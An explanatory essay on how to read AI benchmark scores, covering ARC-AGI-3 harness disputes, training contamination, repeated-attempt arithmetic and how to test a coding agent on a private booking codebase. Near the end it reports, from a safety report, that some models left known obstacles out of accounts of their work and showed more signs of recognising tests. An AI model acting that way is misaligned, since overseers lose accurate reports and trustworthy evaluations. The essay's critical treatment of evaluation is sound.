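The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) sums up one objection to Astra's 99.9% score. A harness can produce a misleading score. Claude Opus 4.6 got 97.1% on one game with software that people had written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. But OpenAI's harness for Astra contained nothing about the games. Chollet drew this distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepting general settings available to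 every customer but ruling out software built for the benchmark.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored far lower than Astra even with the same kind of settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's score, but only to 38.3%. So the settings can't account for most of Astra's result, even if the two models didn't play exactly the same games. A good argument for keeping the reasoning is that a person playing a game remembers why they made the last move. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

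A more serious concern is that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, since it was the first of these models built after the test's format was public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that in a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on the genre, but the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

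Quite narrow systems can also do respectably on the grid puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the grids. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Case and Danger see this as evidence that symbolic search can show some fluid intelligence. A critic could equally conclude that part of the test doesn't require general intelligence, and the score is consistent with both interpretations.

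ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. If the second-best player finishes a level in 15 moves and a typical player needs 20, the typical player's score on that level is (15/20)², or 56%. In ARC Prize's comparison, Astra with the provider's harness used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median player who completed them. This is strong evidence that Astra learns the games quickly once it starts playing.

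Astra's score is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his definition also takes into account what a system knew and practised beforehand. The score leaves out Astra's training, which probably involved far more text and practice than anyone could get through in a lifetime. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

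### Testing an agent on one job

Suppose the owner of the rental flats wants to know whether a coding agent can maintain the booking software. A sensible start would be to give the agent the same descriptions that programmers worked from for 30 changes made in the last few months. If the code is private and the changes are recent, the agent can't have stored the answers. For each task, someone who hasn't seen the original solution should first write one from the description and run the tests on it, a check that would have exposed the problem with `get_annotation`.

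A few tasks should change a familiar rule. For example, the two bookings total 600 euros for 10 nights, an average of 60 euros a night. Another guest cancels a four-night, 300-euro stay at the last minute, and a new rule counts late cancellations as half a stay. The cancellation therefore adds two nights and 150 euros, so the right answer is 750 / 12, or 62.50 euros. A model that keeps the usual formula still gets 60. One that updates only the money gets 75, and one that updates only the nights gets 50.

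The owner should also search the agent's code for long matches with public code, and look for details the task didn't supply, such as an unexplained `edit_only`. A match is a reason to test the agent on a task less similar to public code, but it doesn't automatically mean the agent should fail.

A score of 70% means little unless we know how a programmer would do on the same tasks with the same documents, tools and time. ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs during the games. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

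The number of attempts can change a result completely. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task each time, independently of earlier attempts, then over five attempts its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

and its chance of succeeding every time is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The first figure matters if a reliable test can pick out the good attempt. The second matters if the owner will use whatever the agent produces. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions.

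Testers learn the most from failures when they sort them by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an overall success rate of 46% for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a separate breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users. Someone who knew only the overall rate would trust the agents too much to write serving code and too little to monitor training runs.

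An agent can pass every task in a small test and still fail some of the time. An agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing 30 independent tasks in a row (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score on 30 tasks doesn't rule out a failure rate close to 10%.

### When it matters how the model does it

If the owner wants a script that groups bookings by month, a recalled script that works is as useful as an original one. The owner can check whether the model can do the job by running the script on real bookings, without any theory about pattern recognition. The mechanism matters when the owner wants to predict how the model will do on work that nobody has tried yet. A model that gets 60 euros by recalling a standard function may fail when the cancellation rule changes, while one that works from the rule should still get the right answer.

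Buyers therefore need both kinds of test if their work changes. They also need to read vendors' comparisons closely. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. But the two models ran at different settings, and Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine that used another model as a fallback. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would raise its score by 3.7 points, about two thirds of the gap.

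An agent's account of its work is a poor substitute for checking the work itself. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done, according to OpenAI's safety report on the two models, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Forecasters have to work out whether a trend in scores comes from the models or from the test. A model that solved every task in SWE-bench Verified except the 82 with serious flaws would have scored 83.6%. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, which might have looked like slowing progress, but there was little room left to improve without passing flawed tasks. Astra had nearly a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 just four months after a score of 0.43% in May could easily have suggested that models were years away from learning unfamiliar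 games.

Beliefs about how models work can also mislead forecasters. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the models won, as a system that tries moves blindly would. Instead, it found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A forecaster who expects pattern recognition to fail on some kind of work should name the work and a date in advance.

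A working method of attacking a computer system does the same damage whether the model remembered it or worked it out, so safety evaluators should count both. To test transfer, meaning whether the model could attack a system unlike any in its training data, they need fresh targets. In both cases, the model needs good tools and enough attempts. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. If that had been a test of a dangerous ability, evaluators using the leaderboard's setup would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked it.

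Knowing what a model can do isn't enough to predict how it will behave. The same safety report found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave well in them but differently in real use, and running more tests it recognises won't reveal the difference.
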